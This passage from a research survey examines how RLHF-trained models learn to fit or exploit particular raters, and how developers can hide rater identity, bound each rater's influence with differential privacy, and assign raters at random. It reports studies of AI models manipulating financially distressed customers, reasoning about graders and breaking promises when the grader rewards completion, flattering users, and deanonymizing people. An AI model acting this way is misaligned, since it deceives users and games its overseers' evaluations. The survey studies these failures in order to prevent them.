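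Models may be able to exploit a person's weak points without being trained on ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant for scripted customers, with a hidden instruction to sell the option they would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen of the models pushed the option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to take it. With the nine open models, customers who said money was tight were 10.4 percentage points more likely to face this tactic than customers who said it was no issue, after subtracting the difference that existed without the instruction. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the option, so this behaviour is avoidable. In this experiment the goal came from an instruction, whereas in RLHF it would have to come from the reward.

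There is less evidence from real people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes training a production chatbot on its users' reactions. Reward models that predicted a thumbs up were unsuitable for training the policy directly. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could score well by detecting the kind of conversation without judging the reply. The reward models also relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A policy trained against such a model could exploit these cues about the situation and the user's mood without knowing who the user was.

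It is harder to say how many real raters are gameable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this was reasonable, because the user was often right. But where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

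These figures count against the idea that most raters simply reward flattery. They are less informative about whether a model could target particular raters, because an average over all raters can be near zero while a few people consistently reward agreement. Researchers would have to compare many choices by each rater to find those people. The study also did not train any model on the comparisons.

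### Reasoning about the grader

Besides picking up cues from the person in the conversation, a model can form beliefs during training about how its work will be judged and apply them to new tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in unreleased training versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. On tests designed to bring the behaviour out, two versions reasoned explicitly about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

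A model can reason about a grader without acting on that reasoning, so the researchers tested its effect on behavior separately. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a version from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both copies were taught what the grader rewards and what leadership values, so the gap shows that the late version followed the grader's preference over leadership's when the two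 conflicted.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence on Anthropic's models. Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

In all this work, "the grader" means a type of judge, usually an automated process that scores code, so the results don't show whether a model can recognize a named individual. But if a model can tell whether a program, a paid rater or a user will judge its answer, it can learn to fit the average judgment of each type separately. Assigning paid raters at random would not help against a model that had learned what paid raters in general reward, because that belief is equally useful whichever rater gets the task. It is unclear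 whether models hold such detailed beliefs about human raters, since the o3 experiments covered coding tasks and automated graders.

### Personalization as the opposite aim

Many developers want models that adapt to each user, though the discussion so far has treated adapting to a rater as a failure. Methods for adapting to users give the model the information about individuals that a pooled design withholds. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues for personalisation on the grounds that people can legitimately disagree about style, such as how formal or long an answer should be, and about values. If so, the same response can be better for one person than for another, and some of what looks like rater-specific error is a difference in what is good for that person.

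Kirk and colleagues also argue that pooled training is less neutral than it looks. Most projects in 2023 relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, mainly in the United States, and in one OpenAI project five contractors supplied half the data. Models trained this way already adapt to particular people, the crowdworkers, which Kirk and colleagues call "the tyranny of the crowdworker". Deliberate personalization would at least adapt the model to the person who uses it. The benefits they expect are that users will need fewer prompts to get what they want and will have more control over how the model behaves. The risks they list include dependence on the model, profiling, and the reinforcement of users' existing biases.

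Whether a model should adapt to a rater's taste depends largely on who receives the answer. When a paid rater judges a response, someone else will use the model, so adapting to the rater's taste helps nobody. When users rate their own conversations, adapting to their taste can be what they want. But a reward based on their ratings does not separate a preference for short answers from a preference for hearing that gambling is a good idea. Williams and colleagues observe that harmful personalization can look just like a backdoor, which is a behaviour someone plants in a model to appear only in response to a trigger. Here the trigger is the user's profile.

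Experiments suggest that current models already tailor their answers to individual users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, then a message from that user inviting unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of someone other than the user changed it little. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions where models had sided with the user, reversing the preference in the user's profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side.

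The size of the effect varied widely in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that user profiles tended to increase agreement, but context about the user did not make OpenAI's GPT 5.1 more sycophantic. It argues that a model can take account of how people see themselves and still give them constructive criticism. So personalization does not seem to make flattery unavoidable.

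A developer can also learn individual preferences and still produce one answer for everybody. Kirk and colleagues describe a DeepMind project that trained a reward model to predict each person's preferences on moral and political questions, then used an explicit rule to combine the predictions and find a statement that a whole group could accept. The developer chooses how to weigh people's preferences against one another, and the policy is not rewarded for pleasing any one person in particular.

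For models that adapt to each user, Kirk and colleagues propose limits at three levels. Governments would forbid some behaviour outright, companies would add their own restrictions, and users would set their preferences within what remained. Governments or companies would presumably forbid a model from encouraging an addiction. To enforce that, somebody would have to test the model with the kinds of user profile that trigger the behaviour, because the policy that targeted 2% of users looked normal on the standard tests.

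## Keeping rater identity out of training

A policy can tailor its answers to particular raters only if something in training reveals who is judging. Names and account numbers are the most obvious clues and the easiest to delete. The prompts that raters write, the earlier turns of a conversation, and the language and timing of a batch of work can also reveal identity. Each of these needs its own remedy, and every remedy leaves some identifying information in place. Researchers have therefore developed training methods that limit how far a model can depend on any one rater, whether or not it can identify that rater.

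### Identifiers

The Community Alignment dataset is meant to support research on personalization, so it includes many conversations from each rater, and 44% of the judgments come with a written explanation. A developer training one model for everybody on such data can drop the rater's identifier and the explanation before training. That removes the direct benefit that Geva and colleagues measured when they put the writer's identifier in front of each example.

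Deleting names from text is much less effective. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each person's posts, removing names, handles and personal links but keeping details like employers and interests. An agent with web search then identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars a person. These people had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most. But the agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, although the researchers could check those matches only by hand.

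A reward model cannot search the web, but its task is easier because it only has to distinguish a rater from the others in the pool.

Developers should hide rater identifiers from the model but keep a separate record of who rated what. They need that record to see how much each person contributes and to weight raters by accuracy.

### Prompts that raters write

When prompts can identify the rater, the simplest remedy is to have one person write the prompt and another rate the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset built this way. Its prompts come from WildChat and ShareGPT, a similar collection, and three to five independent annotators judged each pair of responses. The prompts still reveal a lot about their writers, but they don't help predict the rater if raters are chosen independently of the prompt.

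A prompt often reveals what kind of rater will judge the answer. The annotators who judged HelpSteer3's code, science and multilingual prompts had to meet a higher standard than those who judged general ones. A prompt about code therefore reveals that a more qualified group will judge the answer, and a model can learn what that group rewards. Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers also has a drawback, since the rater has to guess what the writer wanted.

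If the same person must do both, the developer can have a language model paraphrase the prompts. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had an agent explain which features of a news article pointed to its author, then used the explanation to guide a rewrite. They report that this made authors harder to identify while preserving the articles' meaning. But paraphrasing mainly removes style. If a prompt mentions a rare illness or an unusual job, the paraphrase will too. In the Hacker News experiment, the agent worked from a summary and didn't need the original wording, so a paraphrase that kept the same facts would probably not have stopped it.

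A more specific rewrite puts raters' opinions in the third person. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that language models were much less likely to adopt a wrong opinion introduced with "They believe" than one introduced with "I believe". They followed wrong opinions about equally whether or not the person claimed expertise. Using the third person might therefore give a policy fewer chances to earn reward by agreeing. But the experiments tested finished models, not the effect of training on such prompts. Users will also still write "I believe" after release, and a policy that has rarely seen those words in training may handle them badly.

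### Earlier turns, language and timing

Each turn of a conversation reveals more about the user. Williams and colleagues' policy learned to tell simulated users apart by talking to them, even when their opening messages were identical. To keep a model from fitting the user who rates it, a developer can delete any stored profile, shorten the conversation history, or have other people rate the whole conversation.

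Deleting the profile removes only part of the problem. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a long conversation in the invented user's character raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 percentage points even without a profile, while a long conversation about mathematics and science lowered it by 1.45 points. A profile added 7 points when it came directly before the question, but only 1.8 when a conversation in the same character came between them. One explanation they offer is that the conversation already contained much of what the profile would have added. The effect also appeared when the conversation belonged to a different invented user, so some of it is unrelated to identity, and swapping people's histories would not remove that part. Cutting the history entirely would remove the cue, but then the policy would get no practice at long conversations.

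The language of a prompt is a cue to who rated it, even when raters write nothing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a survey that preceded its dataset. The 15,000 participants, from five countries, read researcher-written prompts in their local language, so a prompt in Portuguese meant a rater in Brazil. This cue seems fairly weak, because preferences varied widely within each country. It becomes more serious if only a few people rate a language, since a model that fits the Portuguese-language raters may then be fitting three individuals. Hiring more raters for each language is better than translating everything into English, which would remove the cue but also remove the other languages from training.

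A day's comparisons may come mostly from one shift or one contractor, so if a developer trains on them in the order they arrived, several updates in a row may reflect the same few people. Removing timestamps and shuffling the comparisons prevents this within a dataset. It doesn't help when a developer trains on each new round as it arrives, because that round contains only comparisons from the people who worked on it. Mixing older comparisons into each round dilutes those people's influence. Even without timestamps, prompts about current events will reveal the date.

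### What models learn before any rating

Even perfect removal of rater identity from training would not produce a model that ignores the person it is talking to. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, models trained only to imitate good responses had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as the same models after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

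In one benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The three models sided with the user about 72% of the time before any fine-tuning, and 80% to 92% of the time after learning to imitate good responses. The largest later rise, from 82% to 94% in OLMo 3, came after preference training, in a stage where programs check the answers, so human raters can't have caused it directly.

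These benchmarks measure how much a model agrees with whoever is in the conversation, so they cannot show whether preference training taught it to target particular raters. Flattery that persists after a developer hides rater identity therefore does not show that the hiding failed.

### A bound on each rater's influence

With differential privacy, the developer changes the training procedure so that no single rater can affect the model much, rather than looking for each clue to a rater's identity. Computer scientists designed it to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but limiting a rater's influence also limits how closely the model can fit that rater.

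Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it for raters as follows. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one rater's labels, meaning that rater's choices. M is (ε, δ) user-level label differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible trained models,

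P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

The set O can be any property of the trained model, such as using bullet points in most answers. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one rater can change the probability of that property, and a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.00001 in their experiments.

Suppose a model would have a 1% chance of acquiring some bad habit if a certain rater had answered differently. Ignoring δ, that rater's actual answers can raise the chance to at most 1.1% if ε = 0.1, 2.7% if ε = 1 and 20% if ε = 3. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. These are worst-case limits, and the rater's actual influence may be much smaller.

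The usual way to achieve this is to cap each rater's contribution and add noise. In every step, the developer draws a batch of b raters. For each one, the developer computes the average gradient, the change to the reward model that would fit it better to that person's comparisons. If the gradient is longer than a cap C, the developer shrinks it to length C. The update is then

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b + noise

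where g₁ to g_b are the capped gradients. A rater who changed every answer could move the average by at most 2C/b, so the developer makes the random noise proportional to C/b, large enough to mask a change of that size. Noise accumulates over many steps, and the developer calculates in advance how much each step needs for the whole run to satisfy the chosen ε.

The cap also limits the influence of busy raters, because someone who made 5,000 comparisons can move a given update no further than someone who made 50. But it works only if the developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, since otherwise someone with five accounts gets a separate cap for each.

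### One label or all of a rater's labels

Most work on private preference training protects one comparison at a time. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proved how much error this protection adds to the reward model under the Bradley-Terry model. In the stricter version, each rater randomizes the answer before submitting it. The added error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons cut it to a tenth. In the weaker version, the developer sees the true answers and adds noise during training. The added error is then inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so the same increase cuts it to a hundredth. Their simulations used only synthetic data.

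Training can protect single comparisons with little loss of quality, even in fairly large models. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) observes that reversing a rater's choice without changing the text changes the DPO gradient only along one direction, which the text determines. Its method, PrivDPO, therefore adds randomness only along that direction, by randomly rescaling each example's contribution to the training objective. The paper reports no notable loss of quality in models of up to 32 billion parameters trained this way.

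These methods treat the prompt and responses as public, which is reasonable when the prompt comes from a public dataset but not when the rater wrote it. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) also protects the prompts, because people's messages to Anthropic's model can mention sensitive matters such as health or legal trouble, but its guarantee applies to one dialogue pair at a time.

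A privacy guarantee should cover all of a rater's labels together, because a habit shows up across hundreds of choices and a guarantee for each one separately gives little protection to the whole set. If each label has a guarantee of ε and a rater supplies m labels, the guarantee for that rater is only mε. A guarantee of ε for the rater requires ε/m for each label.

Randomized response, the standard way to protect a single label, becomes much less accurate when it has to protect all of a rater's labels together. It reports the rater's true choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise, so at ε = 3 a single label is accurate 95% of the time. If a rater makes 50 comparisons and the developer wants ε = 3 for all of them together, each label gets ε = 0.06, and the method reports the true choice only 51.5% of the time.

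Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that randomized response reduces the effective number of comparisons by a factor of ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². If 1,800 raters each make 50 comparisons, and each rater's total privacy budget of ε = 3 is split evenly across them, the 90,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 81. If each rater makes only one comparison, the effective number is about 1,475. With a fixed privacy budget per rater, collecting more comparisons from the same raters therefore makes the reward model worse.

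### A method for protecting whole raters

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is a weakness of randomized response and not of user-level privacy in general. Let n be the number of raters, m the number of comparisons each makes, and d the number of parameters the reward model has to learn. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error due to privacy is

- d√m / (√n ε) for randomized response,
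- d√d / (√m n ε) for their own method, AUP-RLHF,
- at least √d / (√m n ε) for any method.

With AUP-RLHF, the error falls as raters do more work, but it still exceeds the theoretical minimum by a factor of d, which can be large.

AUP-RLHF relies on averages varying less than single observations. If each rater's gradient is an average over m comparisons, most raters' gradients should be close together, at a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. At each step, the method first runs a noisy check that most gradients in the batch are close together, and stops training if they aren't. It then removes outliers, always dropping a rater whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half the batch and always keeping one whose gradient is close to those of at least two-thirds. Finally, it averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to the small distance between them. The older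 method scales the noise to the fixed cap C instead.

The proof assumes that every rater follows the same underlying reward function, so their gradients differ only by chance and by which prompts they judged. Real raters have different tastes, and averaging over more comparisons would not remove those differences. The method might then stop, or drop raters with unusual tastes, including those who are right where the majority is wrong. The proof also covers only a linear reward model, which in practice means retraining the last layer of a language model.

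The researchers measured how much noise each method needed on a dataset of Reddit summaries, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed:

| ε | AUP-RLHF, 5 per rater | AUP-RLHF, 50 per rater | Older method, 5 per rater | Older method, 50 per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 2.429 | 1.101 | 2.402 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.461 | 0.726 | 1.182 |
| 8 | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.531 | 0.750 |

Both methods need less noise when more raters each do less of the work, because each update then averages over more of them. At ε = 1 and 50 comparisons per rater, Zhang and colleagues' method needs slightly more noise than the older one, although they state that it always needs less.

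They then trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B to write summaries, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, compared each model's summaries with those it wrote before preference training. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half the time, so the preference training had made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, all the methods improved, and the researchers report that their own method's win rate on Gemma-2-2B rose from 39% to 63%.

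This is a poor trade for anyone trying to prevent rater-fitting. At ε = 3 the formal guarantee is already loose, and the model would have performed better without training on the raters' comparisons. At ε = 8 the training works, but the guarantee for any one rater is very weak. Results may improve with far more raters, since the privacy error falls in proportion to their number. The researchers tested only small models, with the same number of comparisons from every user, and found that their training algorithm was inefficient on complex tasks. The cap and a modest amount of noise could still be useful in practice despite a weak formal guarantee, but this experiment did not measure whether they stopped a model from learning an individual's quirks.

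### When raters share a quirk

The definition compares two datasets that differ in one rater. If k raters share a quirk, the relevant comparison is with a dataset in which all k had answered differently. Changing one rater at a time turns the first dataset into the second, and each change can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. After k changes the factor can reach e^(kε), so the guarantee for the group is only kε. This property is called group privacy, and the same arithmetic weakened the guarantee for a rater with m labels.

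Under a strong guarantee, ε = 0.1, ten raters who share the quirk can raise the chance of the habit appearing from the 1% it would have without the quirk to 2.7%, and thirty can raise it to 20%. With 47 such raters, fewer than 3% of a pool of 1,800, the formula sets no limit. Williams and colleagues' policy learned to target a group that made up 2% of its simulated users, which would be 36 people in this pool. At ε = 3, the formula sets no limit with only two such people.

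Even without the guarantee, the model may not learn the quirk. The caps still apply, so 36 raters have only 36 raters' worth of influence on the average update. But if a cue in the prompt distinguishes them from everyone else, their influence is concentrated on prompts where the others have little, and the pool's size does not dilute it.

No choice of ε avoids this, because a training method that could not respond to what many raters have in common could not respond to their agreement about good answers either, and would learn nothing from them. Differential privacy can help against an exploit that fools one rater in five hundred, but not against one that fools everybody, which noise only makes the policy learn a little more slowly.

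### Voters who recognize the model

Hiding a model's identity from raters can also fail. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena show voters two anonymous responses so that their opinion of a company does not affect the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that someone who can work out which model wrote a response can significantly change the order of the top models by voting selectively for or against it. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena on defences, which include authenticating voters, limiting how often they can vote and detecting suspicious activity. All of these require the site to know more about its voters, and developers who train on the votes have to keep that information away from the model.

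## Random assignment and rotation of raters

If a developer chooses the rater at random after the policy has written its responses, any clues about individual people that remain in the training data won't help the policy predict who will judge them.

### The procedure

For each comparison, the policy writes two responses to a prompt. The developer then draws one rater at random from the pool, shows that rater both responses in random order, and records the choice. The reward model receives the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the rater's name.

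The rater is drawn after the responses are written so that nothing the policy reads can depend on the draw. If a scheduling system picked the rater first, the choice could affect the prompt, its language or a stored profile, and the policy could learn from any of these. If the draw ignores the prompt and any cue, the policy's reward is always the average over the whole pool. In the invented example with 10,000 conversations, the exploit would then earn −0.96 with or without the cue. The reward is no longer the whole pool's average if the prompt's subject decides who can be drawn, as it did for HelpSteer3's code questions.

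The same rater judges both responses so that the rater's generosity cancels out, as it does in Raj's analysis of PRISM. If each response had its own rater, an exploit could win just because its rater was more generous.

Drawing raters at random from whoever is logged in gives more comparisons to people who work long hours, so developers also need to cap each rater's share. In the five-rater example, Exploit A fools only Rater 1. With equal shares it wins 20% of its comparisons with the honest response, but if Rater 1 did 60% of the work, the exploit would win 60% of them.

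Replacing raters protects against a pool that happens to be unusual. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would fall for some exploit. In a pool of five, there is a 16% chance that three or more would, and the exploit would then win most of its comparisons. A policy tries many things, so it will probably find some exploit that fools most of its five raters but only a minority of potential raters. If the developer instead hires five new people for each of ten rounds and trains on all the comparisons together, the chance that most of the 50 would fall for a given exploit of this kind is about 0.1%. A fixed pool of 50 would do just as well, so replacement matters most to a developer who can employ only a few people at a time. However, new raters need training, and the developer learns less about how accurate each one is. Replacement also doesn't help against an exploit that fools 60% of potential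 raters, because new raters are just as likely to fall for it.

### How often to draw

Drawing a new rater for every comparison reveals the least about the rater, but in long conversations each new rater has to read everything that came before. Drawing one rater per conversation avoids that repeated reading. If the rater also writes the user's messages, though, the later turns can reveal who is judging, as they did to Williams and colleagues' policy, so someone else should write those messages. The history can still reveal the rater's preferences if the conversation continues from whichever response the rater preferred. For example, a policy can predict from two bulleted answers in the history that a third will do well.

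Drawing one rater for a whole period, such as a week, is the easiest method to organize and the riskiest. Suppose each of the five raters judges for one week, and the developer updates the policy on that week's comparisons alone. In Rater 1's week, Exploit A wins every time and the policy learns it. The other raters' comparisons would train it away in later weeks, but if Rater 1's week came last, the released model would have the exploit. Keeping all five weeks' comparisons in the training set solves this only if the exploit appeared in every week. If the policy first discovers it in that last week, the other four raters never judge it, and it wins every comparison in the combined data.

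These arguments use invented numbers. To test them on real people, researchers would have to train two policies on the same prompts, one with a fixed panel of raters and one with a changing panel, and then have people from neither panel judge the results.

### What random assignment computes

When one randomly chosen rater judges each comparison, the chance that a response wins equals the share of the pool that prefers it, so the reward model learns from the pool's average win rate. Asking all five raters every time would give the same rate on average, with less noise, but would take five times as many ratings. Using the median of the five scores would reject Exploit A every time, while a randomly drawn rater approves of it one time in five.

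Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns a win rate p into a reward difference:

r(exploit) − r(honest) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| | Win rate against the honest response | Reward difference | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 20% | −1.39 | +0.4 |
| Exploit B | 60% | +0.41 | −0.8 |
| Exploit C | 100% | no upper limit | +2.0 |

With random assignment, the ideal policy at λ = 0.1 cuts the odds of using Exploit A to about a millionth of their original value. Exploit B earns only a small reward, but at the same λ the ideal policy raises even odds of using it to about 98 to 2. No finite difference in score fits Exploit C's 100% win rate, so the estimated gap keeps growing until the developer stops training or a penalty on large scores limits it.

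Averaging scores would reverse the verdicts on Exploits A and B. Rater 1's score of 10 lifts Exploit A's average above the honest response's, and the two scores of 1 pull Exploit B's below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to numerical scores by least squares, the usual method, learns the average score. If randomly drawn raters gave scores out of ten, a policy would therefore get more reward from Exploit A than from the honest response. The protection against Exploit A comes from using comparisons as well as from the random draw. A comparison doesn't record the size of a preference, so it limits the damage from one enthusiastic rater but also discounts a minority's strong objection.

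The noise matters most for rare behaviour. After 100 comparisons with the honest response, Exploit A's observed win rate would fall between 12% and 28% about 95% of the time. After only five comparisons, it would have won at least three about 6% of the time, so a policy that tries many rare exploits will find some that look good by luck.

### The Borda count theorem

A win rate is enough to choose between two responses, but a reward model has to rank many. Halpern and colleagues observed that the usual way of fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an exact version of this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. If raters are anonymous and the developer assigns them at random, the rater's identity is hidden context.

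Let u(a, z) be the value that rater z places on response a, and suppose each rater picks the response they value more. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who pick a over b, counting ties as half. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate over all n responses in the set:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over all responses b

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a small penalty on large scores. Under these conditions, the fitted Bradley-Terry score of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

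The proof starts from the fact that at the best fit, changing any one score slightly does not improve the loss. For each response a this gives

κ r(a) + the sum of σ(r(a) − r(c)) over all other responses c = the sum of p(a, c) over the same responses

where σ is the logistic function and κ is the strength of the penalty. Apart from the penalty term, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

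The ranking can contradict the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which 60% of raters value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For response b, 90% of raters value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and all raters value response c at 2.

| | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Borda count | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 6 |
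| b | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| c | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 | 2 |

Response a beats both others by a majority and has the highest average value. But fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these win rates puts b first, about 0.15 ahead of a, because b beats c so reliably. The model then predicts that 54% of raters prefer b to a, when 60% actually prefer a.

A reward model could favor an exploit that most raters would reject. Suppose a is an honest answer that some people find hard to follow, b is a worse answer in a confident tone, and c is plainly poor. Most raters choose a when they see it beside b, but a policy trained on the resulting reward model would still learn the confident tone. The ranking depends on how often the developer has raters compare each pair. If raters saw a against b twice as often as they saw either against c, the reward model would put a ahead of b by 0.08. In RLHF the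 policy usually writes the responses, so the mix of pairs, and with it the ranking, can change during training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count equals the average of the ranks that individual raters would give it among the alternatives. Someone who adores a response therefore has no more influence than someone who only slightly prefers it to everything else. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot for college applicants has mostly well-off users. Most users would rather not hear about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could also be dangerous, since people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

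If raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, as in ordinary disagreement, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value, except for some unusual distributions. An exploit breaks this condition because it divides raters over one kind of response and not over others.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the case above, people who favour a could help it by voting for c over b, even though they prefer b to c. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters did so, b would fall behind a. Random assignment does not prevent such votes, but it stops raters from seeking out the comparisons where a false vote would count most. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that machine-learning systems often aggregate preferences in this implicit way without anyone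 having examined whether the rule is good.

### Two kinds of judge

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to randomizing the assignment of judges. In Anthropic's data, raters judged some conversations by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless they were. The two sets had different prompts, so a reward model trained on both could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. To hide the standard, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel a randomly chosen half of the data by the other standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original rater, its labels matched the rater's 63% of the time.

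They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the one trained on the mixture. The prompt no longer indicated which standard applied, so the model trained on the mixture compromised between the two.

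Random assignment should work this way when the difference between judges is a quirk. Here the difference was useful, because developers probably want harmful requests judged on harmlessness. A developer should therefore randomize among raters who apply the same instructions, not across raters who apply different ones.

When only one rater judges each comparison, one item can't reveal whether people disagree about it, but a reward model can estimate disagreement from the whole dataset. In the paper's method, distributional preference learning, the model predicts a range of scores for each response. The responses explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, even though the model was not told which standard had produced each label. In one version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted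 range lowered the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In another version, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by two points. The researchers did not train a policy on any of these reward models.

### Randomized assignment in peer review

Computer science conferences have randomized reviewer assignment, mainly to stop cheating. Reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and software combines the bids with the overlap between each paper and the reviewer's own work into a similarity score. Without randomization, the software then chooses the assignment with the highest total similarity. Investigators at some conferences found groups of people who bid on one another's papers to praise them. Others may bid on papers they want rejected.

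Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, set a cap q on the probability that a given reviewer is assigned a given paper. Their algorithm first finds the assignment probabilities that maximize expected similarity under the cap, while giving every paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers. To turn these probabilities into an actual assignment, it repeatedly picks a loop of reviewers and papers and shifts probability around it, until every pair's probability is 0 or 1. It randomizes the sizes of the shifts so that each pair is still matched with its intended probability.

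In a test on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a cap of 50% kept 90.8% of the maximum similarity. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports that the method lowers assignment quality by 5% to 15%.

Jecmen and colleagues also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others, while honest reviewers bid in a pattern modelled on a real conference. Under the standard assignment, the reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to a paper never got it without bidding and always got it by bidding dishonestly. The hundredth-ranked reviewer had a better than one-in-four chance of getting it by bidding dishonestly. With the cap, no reviewer's chance exceeded 50%, though reviewers far from the paper's subject occasionally had a slightly higher chance than under the standard method. The researchers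 point out that nobody can measure how much cheating the method prevents at a real conference, because nobody knows who was cheating.

Random assignment appears to do little harm at real conferences. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, studied a 2021 workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers, which used a cap of 0.5, and one stage of AAAI 2022, which assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers with a cap of 0.52. At the workshop, reviewers' ratings of their own expertise would have been about the same under most of the less random assignments. At AAAI, caps of 0.6 or more would have given slightly higher self-rated expertise. These self-ratings do not show whether the reviews were accurate.

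A 50% cap on the chance of any one assignment would be weak protection in RLHF. Conferences need a cap that high because only a few reviewers know each paper's subject. Drawing three reviewers per paper uniformly from ICLR's 2,435 would give each reviewer a 0.12% chance of being assigned a given paper, but most of those drawn would be unqualified. Many chatbot prompts need no specialist, so a developer with 200 raters can draw one at random from all of them, giving each a 0.5% chance of rating a given prompt. For questions about medicine or unusual programming languages, fewer raters are qualified, so the developer would need a higher cap, closer to the conferences'.

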